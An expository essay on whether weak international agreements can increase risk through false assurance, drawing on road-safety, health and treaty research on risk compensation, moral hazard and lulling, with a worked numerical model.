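# How weak agreements can encourage risk-taking: risk compensation, moral hazard and false assurance

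## What false assurance means and how an agreement could produce it

Governments and companies sign agreements to reduce dangers that none of them can deal with alone, such as arms races, clashes between rival navies or the release of unsafe technology. Many of these agreements are weak. They constrain little by themselves because their terms are vague, nobody checks whether the parties keep them, or there is no penalty for breaking them. One recent example is the understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

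False assurance is the belief that a measure protects more than it does, which leads people to take more risk or do less about the danger. A weak agreement that produced false assurance could leave people less safe than no agreement at all, though defenders of weak agreements usually reply that a little protection is better than none.

Critics of arms control have made this charge for decades. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation, still makes it in its strong form, arguing that arms agreements achieve less than promised and end up harming the security of the United States and its allies. Pacific Forum, another policy institute, objects more narrowly that one more crisis hotline between Washington and Beijing would give "false hope" that the two governments could settle disputes faster.

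### What would count as harm

A disappointing agreement may help less than its supporters hoped, do nothing, or do net harm. Only net harm would support the strong claim that a weak agreement is worse than none, but critics often treat evidence that an agreement fell short of expectations as proof that it did harm.

Road safety offers clear examples of each outcome, many of them collected in the traffic researcher Leonard Evans's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991). Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a curve faster than drivers without them but still kept a larger margin against skidding, so the tyres helped less than their grip alone would suggest. In another study, new traffic signals changed the kinds of crashes at junctions but not the total number. Over five years, cars hit about twice as many pedestrians on painted crossings as on unmarked ones, relative to the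 number of people crossing. Evans's explanation is that the paint made pedestrians feel safer, though drivers did nothing to justify that feeling. If he is right, this is a clear case of false assurance, but the painted crossings were not chosen at random, so some of the difference may have other causes.

The *offset* is the share of a measure's expected safety gain that changes in behaviour cancel. A measure with an offset of 40 per cent is still worth having. At 100 per cent it achieves nothing, and above 100 per cent people would be safer without it. Economic theory does not settle which of these to expect. The best-known formal model, which Sam Peltzman published in 1975, predicts that drivers will trade some of their added safety for speed, but it does not predict how much.

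The broadest evidence on treaties points to small effects more often than to harm. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) gathered 224 studies of international treaties, pooled the 82 better ones, and found that treaties outside trade and finance had mostly failed to produce their intended effects. This is a reason not to expect much from a treaty without enforcement, but it doesn't show that such treaties do harm. It doesn't quite show that they have no effect either, since noisy data can hide a real effect. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a briefing by Poirier and Hoffman on the same review, adds that some treaties may have made things worse. The last part of this section explains why that claim is tentative.

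### The ways it could happen

People who warn about weak agreements have at least six different processes in mind, and often slide from one to another.

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected. The injury researcher James Hedlund says that people "use up" the extra safety. For example, a driver might fit better brakes and then follow the car in front more closely.

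Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss and cannot fully observe one's conduct. For example, the owner of a fully insured bicycle may stop using a second lock, and the insurer will not know.

Lulling happens when people pay less attention to a danger, or do less about it, because a measure seems to have dealt with it. The economist Kip Viscusi named his paper *The Lulling Effect* for the way some parents grow careless with medicines because the bottles have child-resistant caps.

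Crowding out is the loss of support for a stronger measure because a weaker one is already in place. Residents who wanted a footbridge over a busy road may drop the campaign once the council puts up a warning sign.

Window-dressing means joining an agreement for the credit it brings, without intending to change one's behaviour. A smoker does the same thing when they enrol in a quitting course to placate a spouse and keep smoking.

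Legitimised brinkmanship occurs when an agreement makes risky pressure on a rival look normal or acceptable. For example, suppose two neighbours agree that parties must end at eleven. One of them then plays music at full volume until 10:59 and cites the agreement to anyone who complains.

The processes differ in whose behaviour has to change. Risk compensation and moral hazard affect the parties themselves. A government might push harder in a crisis because it trusts the hotline, or neglect its own defences because an ally would share the loss. Lulling can affect officials too, but those who warn about it have mostly worried about everyone else. *Lulling and Stifling* (Krepon, 2014) collects their warnings about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Maxwell Taylor, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, feared "a euphoria in the West" that would wear down vigilance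 and the will to keep paying for defence. The physicist Edward Teller worried that allies might sign while knowing that the treaty made it harder for the United States to help them.

Crowding out happens only if voters, campaigners or legislators would otherwise have demanded more. Window-dressing differs because the signatory, by definition, changes nothing. Any harm comes from onlookers who take the signature at face value and ease their pressure, or from the signatory learning that the credit it gets for signing shields it from criticism. Legitimised brinkmanship requires a rival willing to push and third parties who let it because they now think the rules allow it.

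So evidence for one of these claims is rarely evidence for another. A poll in which voters feel safer after a summit is relevant to whether the public has been lulled, but it is almost no evidence about whether an admiral will sail closer to the other side's ships.

### The chain every version needs

These arguments differ, but in all of them false assurance causes net harm only if four things happen: people notice the agreement, they believe it protects them, that belief leads them to take more risk or let some other precaution lapse, and the added risk is greater than the protection the agreement actually gives.

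Research on drivers reached a similar conclusion. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006), a review of the traffic literature, lists four conditions that Hedlund proposed for judging whether people will compensate for a safety measure. They must be able to see the measure, it must affect them, they must have a motive to change their behaviour, and they must be free to change it.

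Visibility is the easiest condition to check. Most people don't know that the steel beams protecting them inside car doors exist, and Evans reasons that such hidden devices can hardly change how anyone drives. Many international agreements are similarly unknown to the public. A technical accord between two defence ministries cannot make voters complacent if they have never heard of it, though it may have that effect on the ministries.

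False assurance is harder to show, because people's belief in their safety has to be false, or at least too strong. Vrolix describes a model by the psychologist Klebelsberg that separates actual safety from perceived safety. Danger grows when perceived safety rises more than actual safety. People who feel safer because they are safer are not mistaken. *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions* (Viscusi and Cavallo, 1994) tested cigarette lighters with a child-resistant feature on 200 people. The participants did come to think the lighters were safer, but the test found no clear-cut evidence that they overestimated the lighters' safety.

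The strong claim about weak agreements is harder to defend because the emptier an agreement is, the less reason anyone has to trust it, and the officials who negotiated its loopholes know them best. False assurance therefore seems more likely among people who know that an agreement was reached but not what it says than among the governments that signed it.

People who believe an agreement has made them safer may still behave as before, because they have no motive to change or aren't free to. A navy may trust a new hotline and keep its old rules of engagement because nobody gains from rewriting them. Hedlund's rule is that people whose behaviour is tightly controlled will not compensate, but a weak agreement controls very little, so it does little to stop people from taking more risks. A treaty with inspectors and hard limits might reassure people just as much while leaving them less room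 to do so.

Many arguments about false assurance stop before the last link, which is whether the added risk outweighs the protection. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used phone location data to compare Americans' movements before and after their states and counties ordered them to wear masks. People under the orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more. This is large-scale evidence of risk compensation, but Yan and colleagues could not tell whether transmission rose or fell on balance, because the masks also gave some protection.

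The more a measure protects people, the more extra risk they must take before it does net harm. Vrolix reports that seat belts cut the chance of death for people in the front seats by 40 to 50 per cent. If a belt halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash, the driver would have to get into twice as many equally severe crashes to cancel the benefit, and few people change their driving that much.

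Treaties often provide much less protection to begin with. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it, and argue that most treaties require only modest departures. If an agreement writes down what both sides already intended, it adds almost no protection, and even a little complacency makes it a net loss. This is the best argument for taking the strong claim seriously, but it holds only if people overrate an agreement that gives them little reason to.

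Two of the six processes fit the chain a little loosely. In legitimised brinkmanship, the mistaken belief may be that the pressure is acceptable rather than that anyone is protected. In crowding out, the lapsed precaution is a stronger measure that never came about, so the size of the loss depends on what chance that measure had, and there is no loss if it had none.

### Why the harm is hard to prove

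Showing that an agreement did net harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if nobody had signed, which we can't observe. Peltzman faced the same difficulty with car safety rules, even though he had decades of data on a very common event. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls asking a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without the regulations and compare it with the actual rate. The assistant could find no benefit. Peltzman now says that if an undergraduate handed in that work as a term paper, "I would ask her to redo it." He still believes that people offset safety measures by taking more risks, but the size of the effect remains in dispute.

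The obvious substitute is to compare those who adopted a measure with those who did not, but this comparison is prone to a *selection effect*, a misleading correlation that arises because the two groups already differed. German insurance data showed more crashes among cars with anti-lock brakes than among similar cars without them. That could mean risk compensation with an offset above 100 per cent, but it could equally mean that riskier drivers chose to buy the brakes.

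States choose deliberately which treaties to join. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) examined Article VIII, an International Monetary Fund rule whose signatories promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. The data covered up to 133 countries over three decades. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent about four years before they signed. The Fund generally urged countries to sign after they had lifted their restrictions. Anyone who simply compared signatories with other countries would therefore credit the treaty with a change that came before signing.

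Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both select willing states and hold them to their word when they are later tempted to break it. They also argued that a state may reform early because it plans to sign, which would make the early reform partly an effect of the treaty. They thought the early shift was not so large anyway, since in one set of matched countries restrictions fell only from 70.5 to 65.9 per cent over those four years. Simmons had originally estimated that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely; Simmons and Hopkins report von Stein's figure as 13. The two sides could not agree on the size of the effect even with thousands of yearly observations of a single, clearly worded rule, and arms agreements between great powers offer only a handful of cases.

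Selection can make a treaty look better than it is, as von Stein argues it did here, but it can also make a harmless treaty look harmful. Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients decide whether to take the drug. If the sick take it and the healthy don't, those who took it will look worse off even if the drug does no harm. Selection may be why members of human rights treaties looked more abusive than non-members in several studies. When the political scientist Yonatan Lupu corrected for which states tend to sign, the women's rights treaty appeared to have helped, while the treaties on civil rights and torture showed no significant effect on violent abuses.

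The effects of agreements between rivals are especially hard to judge, because rivals tend to sign when relations are already changing. Suppose two governments sign a vague accord during a thaw and both then cut their patrols. The thaw could have caused both the accord and the cuts, but a critic will conclude that the accord lulled the governments into cutting. If they instead sign after a near-collision and the incidents continue, the accord may have slowed a deterioration that was already under way, even though it looks useless or harmful.

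Researchers studying drivers can avoid this problem by deciding who receives the protection. In Munich, they randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without anti-lock brakes, so riskier drivers could not choose the better brakes. Drivers with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others. The total did not change, but the extra crashes were milder than the ones the brakes prevented. Evans interprets this as a reduction in harm, though a smaller one than expected. This result is much more favourable than the insurance figures suggested. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) put construction workers on a real sloping roof inside a virtual scene that made it feel twenty feet high, and monitored their movements and bodily responses under three levels of safety protection.

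Researchers can run experiments with voters too, telling a random half of a sample about a new treaty and then asking everyone how worried they are and what further measures they would support. Such an experiment tests whether the news changes beliefs and stated preferences, but not whether anyone ends up less safe.

Researchers cannot randomly assign treaties to nuclear powers. There are very few such states, and their leaders write the terms themselves. War between them, the outcome that matters most, is so rare that decades of peace could follow a treaty that helped, did nothing or slightly raised the danger. Historians can often find out who noticed an agreement, what they believed about it and what they did next. But to judge whether the added risk outweighed the protection, they have to estimate how likely war was with the agreement and how likely it would have been without it.

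## Why people take more risk when they feel protected

People usually get something in return for taking a risk. A driver who speeds arrives earlier or enjoys the ride, and holds back only because a crash would hurt. If a new device makes crashes seem rarer or milder, the driver has less reason to hold back, and driving a little faster becomes worthwhile. Peltzman built his 1975 model on this trade between safety and what he called driving intensity, which covers speed, thrills and recklessness. The driver in his model sensibly weighs safety against other goods, and gives up some of it when taking risks seems less dangerous.

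### A worked example

Suppose a driver decides how much risk to take, and call that amount x. Let s be the share of the resulting harm that a safety measure really removes, and ŝ ("s-hat") the share that the driver believes it removes. The driver picks the x that gives the highest value of

10x − x²/2 − 4(1 − ŝ)x

Here 10x is the benefit of driving faster or more boldly, and subtracting x²/2 makes each extra unit of boldness worth less than the one before. The rest is the harm the driver expects, which is 4 per unit of risk without protection and less if the driver trusts the measure. The driver's best choice is x = 6 + 4ŝ. The actual harm is 4(1 − s)x, which depends on both the real protection, s, and the driver's choice, x.

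| Situation | Believed protection (ŝ) | Real protection (s) | Risk-taking (x) | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 0 | 0 | 6 | 24 |
| Measure works, driver judges it correctly | 0.25 | 0.25 | 7 | 21 |
| Measure works, driver doesn't notice it | 0 | 0.25 | 6 | 18 |
| Measure does nothing, driver trusts it | 0.25 | 0 | 7 | 28 |
| Break-even | 0.25 | about 0.14 | 7 | 24 |

Without any safety measure, the harm is 24. A device that removes a quarter of the harm would reduce it by 6, to 18, if nobody drove differently. But a driver who judges the device's effect correctly raises their speed from 6 to 7, so harm falls by only 3, to 21. The faster driving offsets 50 per cent of the expected reduction. The driver is still better off, with both less harm and a higher speed.

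If the device does nothing but the driver trusts it just as much, the driver still chooses 7, because the choice depends only on ŝ, and harm rises to 28. People act on how much protection they think they have, even though the benefit depends on how much they actually have.

A measure can protect people less than they expect and still reduce harm. If the driver believes the protection is 0.25, harm returns to its old level of 24 when the real figure is one-seventh, or about 0.14. In this example, a measure does net harm only if it provides less than about 57 per cent of the protection people expect.

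Other numbers would put the threshold elsewhere, and with some of them even an accurate belief leads to net harm. If each unit of risk does 6 units of harm instead of 4, an unprotected driver chooses x = 4 and the harm is again 24. If the driver then gets a device that removes a quarter of the harm, and judges its effect correctly, x rises to 5.5 and harm to 24.75. Fear had been restraining this driver more, so the driver had more caution to give up. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, allow for the same possibility in their version of Peltzman's model, where a driver who buys an airbag can end up less safe than before.

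Evans doubts that people drive like this. He finds it hard to imagine a drunk driver early on Sunday morning speeding up to get home at 1:42 instead of 1:45. He also cites a survey in Kuwait in which 30 per cent of car occupants had no destination and were just keeping cool in the air conditioning. Evans is right that nobody does this arithmetic at the wheel. But people can respond to feeling safer without calculating anything, and the example assumes only that they respond.

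### Measuring the response

To compare measures as different as tyres and traffic signals, Evans uses one equation:

actual safety change = (1 + f) × expected safety change

The expected change is what engineers would predict if people didn't change their behavior. The feedback factor f describes how people respond. If they don't respond, f is 0 and the measure has its full predicted effect. The offset is −f, so the correctly judged device in the worked example has an f of −0.5. A measure does net harm when f is below −1.

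In one experiment, drivers used up about three-quarters of an added safety margin and kept the rest. They waited at a junction on private roads and decided the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. When the experimenters let the waiting car accelerate harder, which added half a second to the margin, the drivers accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter.

Evans's example of a value below −1 comes from Israel, where engineers made green lights blink for their last two or three seconds to warn drivers that yellow was coming. Crashes went up, and Evans suspects that drivers used the warning to hurry through the light, and that some then changed their minds and braked in front of another car.

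The factor can also be positive. Evans estimates it at between −0.1 and 0.2 for laws that require drivers to wear seat belts, and suggests that fastening a belt may remind some drivers that crashes happen.

The equation gives odd results when a measure provides very little protection, which matters for weak agreements. For example, people might believe that a device provides protection of 0.25 when it really provides 0.05. If their driving did not change, the device would reduce harm by 1.2. Because it encourages riskier driving, harm instead rises by 2.6, so f is about −3.2 and the offset is over 300 per cent. Yet these drivers changed their behaviour no more than the drivers with the good device, since both groups moved from 6 to 7. If the device provides no protection, there is no expected gain to multiply, so f is undefined. A very large offset may therefore be due more to a measure's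 weak protection than to a large change in behaviour.

### Whether people cancel every safety gain

Peltzman's theory implies only that f is negative. In 1975 he went further and estimated that American car safety rules had no effect on the total death rate, which means an f of −1.

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in his theory of risk homeostasis. According to Wilde, people constantly compare the risk they feel with a target level they are willing to accept, and adjust their behavior until the two match, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. A safer road lowers the felt risk below the target, so drivers speed up until it returns to that level. In the long run, f would be −1 for every measure except those that change the target. Wilde therefore proposed rewarding drivers who hadn't crashed and punishing those who had.

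The psychologists Gibson and Crooks described the idea before Wilde. They wrote in 1938 that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer, because drivers would soon learn the shorter stopping distance and keep the same relative safety margin. A decade later the statistician Smeed agreed that there would nearly always be "a tendency of this sort", but he saw no reason why it should exactly cancel each improvement.

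Supporters of homeostasis often cite Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at first, but Vrolix reports that accident rates returned to their earlier levels within a year. The episode is good evidence that people take more care when a situation feels dangerous, but it does little to show that they have a fixed target for risk. Once everyone was used to driving on the right, it was no more dangerous than driving on the left, so accident rates would have returned to normal even without a target.

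Evans argues against risk homeostasis theory by pointing to how much road risk varies. Per mile travelled, deaths on some rural American roads were more than nine times as frequent as on urban motorways, and deaths on all American roads were more than ten times as frequent in 1921 as in 1988. Drivers who kept their risk constant could not have produced such differences. A defender can reply that drivers keep the risk they feel constant, but Wilde never explained how to measure the level of risk they aim for, and Evans objects that no crash statistics could ever refute a theory about feelings nobody can measure. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor tested the claim that people cancel a safety gain by adjusting how they drive, switching to another way of travelling or avoiding the danger altogether, and they also describe the theory's empirical support as slight.

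The evidence against risk homeostasis does not rule out partial compensation. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a 2023 study, treats compensation as behaviour that researchers can observe and homeostasis as one proposed explanation of it. Critics who argue that states will take enough extra risk to cancel the safety gained from any agreement, however good, therefore need something as strong as homeostasis, and the evidence from roads is against it.

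### What car safety laws did

Peltzman used American accident data for 1947 to 1972 to estimate what the death rate would have been without the federal safety rules of the 1960s. He worked out how the rate had varied before the rules with income, alcohol, speed, the share of young drivers and the cost of accidents, then projected those patterns forward. Alongside the unchanged total, he found a shift in deaths from car occupants to pedestrians and more accidents that damaged only property, as one would expect if better-protected drivers took more risks. The abstract of his longer study from the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), was guarded about the mechanism, calling the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

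This method depends on the projection. If other causes would have pushed deaths up after 1966, the rules saved lives that the comparison misses. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data. He cited other studies in which seat belts and the federal standards had substantially reduced deaths among people in crashes. He also found no support for the idea that drivers take risks to save time for earning money.

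Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, repeated Peltzman's analysis with data up to 1981 and added influences he had left out, including the weight of cars and the shares of traffic on rural roads and motorways. They found signs of offsetting in extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved inside cars. They concluded that the engineering effects "appear to swamp the behavioural responses", which puts f well above −1. Nine more years of data and a few more variables reversed Peltzman's result, which shows how fragile estimates from a single country's history can be.

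Seat-belt laws allow a better test because American states adopted them at different times from December 1984 onwards. Researchers can account for nationwide changes by comparing states that had just passed a law with states that had not. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists provide a more specific test, because a driver's belt can't protect them. If belts make drivers careless, these deaths should rise.

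Several early studies found this. After Britain made seat belts compulsory in 1983, deaths and serious injuries among car drivers fell by 23 per cent, while deaths rose by 7.8 per cent among pedestrians and 13.4 per cent among cyclists. Harvey and Durbin, the statisticians who produced these figures for Parliament, did not rule out causes other than the law.

Cohen and Einav (2003) used data on belt use and deaths in every American state from 1983 to 1997 in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*. They argued that some earlier studies had the causation backwards, because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. That makes belt use and deaths rise together even if belts don't change how anyone drives. To avoid this problem, they looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws caused. Deaths among people in cars fell, and deaths among people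 outside them did not change significantly.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let the police stop a car solely because someone wasn't wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 per cent. Most of their estimates again showed no effect on pedestrians and cyclists. But when they gave more populous states more weight, three of four estimates linked a switch from weak to strict enforcement with more deaths outside cars. Compensation would produce this pattern, so their work makes a large offset unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

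Seat belts roughly halve a wearer's chance of dying in a crash, so a reduction of 5 to 9 per cent may look small. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, emphasise that crash tests and police records yield reductions of 40 to 60 per cent, while studies of whole states yield about 10. They fault the larger figures for coming only from crashes, which leaves out everyone who avoided one, and they think that riskier driving by people who feel protected explains part of the gap.

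Most of the gap has a simpler cause. The studies measure different things, as Maheshri and Winston concede, and a law can save only the people who start wearing belts because of it. In Cohen and Einav's data, about 30 per cent of people wore belts before the laws, and strict laws raised that by about 22 percentage points. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk by 45 per cent, such a law should reduce deaths in cars by only about 11 per cent, even if nobody drives differently. The measured fall of 5 to 9 per cent is roughly a fifth to a half smaller than that.

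Risk compensation could explain why seat belt laws saved fewer lives than predicted, but so could a selection effect. Cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law and were already less likely to crash, so their belts save fewer lives than the average belt would. The lack of a clear rise in pedestrian deaths favours the selection effect. Attributing the whole shortfall to compensation will exaggerate how much people compensate.

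### Brakes and airbags

The traffic researcher Rune Elvik expects drivers to compensate more for measures that help prevent crashes, such as better brakes, than for those that soften them, such as belts and airbags. Several of the studies in Vrolix's review support this. Drivers notice the effect of better brakes every time they slow down. They get no such feedback from an airbag, and the death it might prevent is too remote to affect how they drive.

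Anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, are therefore a likely place to find a large offset. The Munich taxi trial was designed to test Wilde's theory on them. Researchers recorded accidents from 1981 to 1983, when the brakes were still rare, and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. One forecast based on older crash records had suggested that fitting the brakes to every car in Germany would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15 per cent. In the trial, taxis with the brakes crashed as often as those without, though less severely. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports that the trial identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how safe they were in some conditions. Evans mentions that on snow and ice, drivers reduced their caution by more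 than the brakes justified.

That overestimate is false assurance in the strict sense, observed in a randomised trial. But ordinary motorists may respond less than taxi drivers, who drive all day and may earn more by finishing trips sooner, so they had unusually good reasons to learn what the brakes could do and to use it.

An American study looked for the same response among ordinary motorists and didn't find it. For *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) hid a laser speed gun and a video camera beside roads in Ohio and used number plates to identify cars with anti-lock brakes. These cars were slightly faster on average at every site, but the differences were not statistically significant on either wet or dry roads. Mazzae and colleagues concluded that drivers were not adapting to the brakes in real traffic. Their data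 don't support such a broad conclusion, because speed is only one way to take risks, and the Munich drivers had also become less attentive.

The response was probably weak because drivers knew too little about anti-lock brakes. In a national telephone survey from the same research programme, many drivers didn't know what the brakes did, and some didn't know whether their own car had them. On a closed course, people who had heard an explanation of the benefits and practised with the brakes drove faster and braked later than people who had heard no explanation and drove cars without anti-lock brakes. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the brakes, but it fits the worked example, in which a driver who doesn't notice a device doesn't respond to it.

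Winston and colleagues studied individual drivers instead of whole populations. They followed 1,307 motorists in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. About 270 of them switched to a car with an airbag, and a similar number switched to one with anti-lock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to switch. Even so, neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, although federal engineers had expected early airbags to reduce the chance of injury by 20 per cent. Winston and colleagues inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

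The selection effect helps Winston and colleagues' argument, since careful people should have crashed less anyway, but the sample included too few injuries. It contained 614 accidents that damaged only property and just 16 in which someone was evidently hurt. Even if every driver had owned an airbag, a 20 per cent reduction in these injury accidents would have meant about three fewer cases, which no statistical method could reliably detect. The researchers also had no record of how fast anyone drove. Their result is compatible with both full compensation and none.

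### Helmets, masks and medicines

Research on health and sport has found much the same. Some experiments show clear changes in behaviour, but there is little sign of net harm. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, asked people to wear an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, then measured how much risk they took in laboratory tasks. Those wearing the helmet took more risk, even though the tasks involved no danger that a helmet could reduce. If the result holds up, feeling protected can lead people to take more risks that have nothing to do with the protection. The worked example does not allow for such a response, and neither does any theory in which people weigh one specific danger.

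The effect is hard to find outside the laboratory. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a 2023 review of meta-analyses, describes a study of crash data by Olivier and Creighton in which adjusting for possible risk compensation barely changed the estimate of how well helmets protect. According to the review, the reduction in deaths and serious injuries probably outweighs any change in cyclists' behaviour, though it leaves open whether that change is for better or worse.

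Protection may also change how other people behave. Walker measured how closely cars overtook him on his bicycle and argued that they came closer when he wore a helmet. *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* reanalysed his data and found no link between wearing a helmet and dangerously close passes. Both analyses cover only one cyclist.

Risk compensation is easier to see with masks. The 2023 mask study found that people stand closer to someone who is wearing one, but that this compensation was at best partial. Like the phone data from Yan and colleagues, the study shows that people respond to protection, but it also suggests that they don't use up all of it.

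However, people who take more risk after a protective measure don't always do so because they feel safer. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article about drugs to prevent HIV infection, says that researchers often confuse risk compensation with disinhibition. A disinhibited person, such as a drunk person who takes a sexual risk, has stopped caring about the risk but doesn't necessarily believe that it has become smaller. The same confusion can arise over governments, because a leader who becomes more aggressive after signing an agreement may trust it too much, or may have stopped worrying about the consequences for other reasons.

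### Which of Hedlund's conditions a treaty meets

Roads and clinics differ from summits, so the useful idea to apply to summits is Hedlund's test of whether people notice a measure, are affected by it, and have both a motive and the freedom to respond.

Even people who have heard of a treaty learn about it differently from how drivers learn about better brakes. Drivers find out that their brakes have improved by using them, which also shows them roughly how good the brakes are. People learn from a signing ceremony that an agreement exists, but very little about how well it works, so the ceremony can raise ŝ even when it gives them no information about s.

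It is less certain that a treaty affects anyone. Hedlund is describing changes in how a task feels or how dangerous it seems. An agreement with precise rules may change what a ship's captain does at sea, but a vague one can work only by changing how dangerous the rival seems. For most voters the danger of war is remote, and Evans argues that remote dangers have little influence on daily conduct. In his view, the prospect of a $20 fine does more to control speed than the link between speed and death. He adds that people would drive very carefully in a car full of dynamite that would explode at the slightest bump. Leaders in a military crisis are closer to that situation than voters in peacetime, so believing that an agreement will prevent escalation could change their behavior more.

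Elvik points out that people can relax a precaution only if the danger had made them adopt it. For example, drivers who slowed down because a road was narrow will speed up when engineers widen it. This condition rules out many cases. A government that has refrained from pressing a rival because it fears war may press harder once it feels safer. But if it refrained because it had too few ships, or because it wanted nothing from the rival, the agreement does not remove the restraint. Critics who expect a treaty to embolden a government therefore need evidence that fear had held it back.

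Budgets, legislatures, allies and standing orders slow governments down when they try to change course, even though no police force can fine them as it can drivers. A president can adopt a tougher tone within a day, but a decision to build fewer submarines takes years to have any effect. Risk compensation could therefore appear soon after an agreement in what governments say and how they behave in crises, but only later in military spending, when many other things will also have changed.

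The road evidence is a poor guide to the size of the effect among governments, because governments differ from drivers in two ways. First, a clash between rivals depends on what both of them do. Suppose two governments each raise their risk-taking from 6 to 7, as the driver did, and the danger of a clash is proportional to the two numbers multiplied together. Without real protection, the danger rises from 36 to 49, an increase of 36 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for the lone driver's harm. Even if an agreement removed a quarter of the danger, it would still be 36.75, slightly higher than before. This result depends on the two risks multiplying. If one side becomes more careful when the other grows bolder, the danger rises less or may even fall.

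The other difference is how quickly people find out they were wrong. A driver who trusts the brakes too much on ice will probably skid a little and slow down before having a serious crash. Governments get few such warnings, because serious crises are rare and each one has many causes. A mistaken belief about an agreement can therefore last for years, perhaps until a crisis corrects it.

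## How a danger that seems handled gets less attention

Lulling happens when people stop watching a danger because it seems to be under control, even if they gain little by doing so. A parent who no longer checks that the medicine cupboard is locked saves only a little effort, and may never have decided to stop. By contrast, a driver who speeds up because of better brakes gets a quicker trip.

Parents can become less vigilant by a rational route or a perceptual one. On the rational route, they work out that checking is no longer worth the effort. On the perceptual route, they overrate the protection or just stop thinking about the danger.

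### When it makes sense to stop checking

Suppose that checking the cupboard takes a parent 2 units of effort a month, and that a poisoning would be a loss of 1,000 on the same scale. Without checks, the chance of a poisoning is 0.5 per cent a month, and checking always prevents it. Each month, checking prevents an expected loss of 5 and takes 2 units of effort. If a new bottle cap cuts the chance to 0.1 per cent, checking prevents an expected loss of only 1 but takes the same effort, so a well-informed parent stops checking.

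The child was safe before, because the parent checked, and now has a 0.1 per cent risk of poisoning each month. Poisonings go up even though the cap works and the parent has made no mistake. By the parent's reckoning the family is better off, since it loses 1 a month instead of 2. This can happen because the precaution is all or nothing. So a rise in accidents after a safety measure doesn't prove that the measure gave anyone a false sense of safety.

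If the cap only cuts the chance to 0.4 per cent, but the parent believes the bottle is childproof, the parent still stops checking. This saves 2 units of effort but leaves the family with an expected loss of 4 a month. This false assurance makes the family worse off even by the parent's own standards.

Both parents leave the cupboard unlocked, so a researcher can't tell from that alone which one is weighing the risk against the inconvenience and which has stopped thinking about the danger. The researcher could ask them how well they think the cap works and compare their answers with its performance. The researcher could also see how they respond when a more poisonous medicine comes into the house. The parent who is weighing the risk should start checking again, while the other may not.

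The lighter trial by Viscusi and Cavallo comes close to the first test. In the trial, 38 per cent of the children could work an ordinary lighter and only 5 per cent could work the child-resistant one, a drop of 87 per cent. Their parents' sense of danger fell by 38 per cent. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but the parents seem to have relaxed less than the device justified. Still, 48 per cent expected parents to take less care over where they left the new lighters. Even so, after a federal standard made the feature compulsory in 1994, lighter injuries among American children under five fell by 71 per cent relative to the trend among adults.

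### Viscusi's study of medicine caps

Viscusi had found a much worse result with medicines. In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), he looked for a change in the trend of child poisonings at that date. He found no significant change in aspirin poisonings. Poisonings from painkillers as a group rose from 1.1 per 1,000 children under five in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980.

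Families were buying more of these painkillers, which explained part of the rise. After accounting for sales, Viscusi found that 47 per cent of the rise remained, as an upward shift that began in 1972. He estimated this shift at 3,500 extra poisonings a year, or roughly one for every 5,000 children under five. Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*, a blog post that reprints his conclusion, misreports these poisonings as deaths.

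A safety cap on an aspirin bottle could lead to poisonings from other bottles because some precautions, such as locking a medicine cupboard, protect against several products at once. If parents stop locking the cupboard because the aspirin has a safety cap, painkillers without one also become easier for children to reach. Viscusi called this an indivisibility in safety precautions. He saw similar patterns for prescription drugs and for cleaning and polishing agents.

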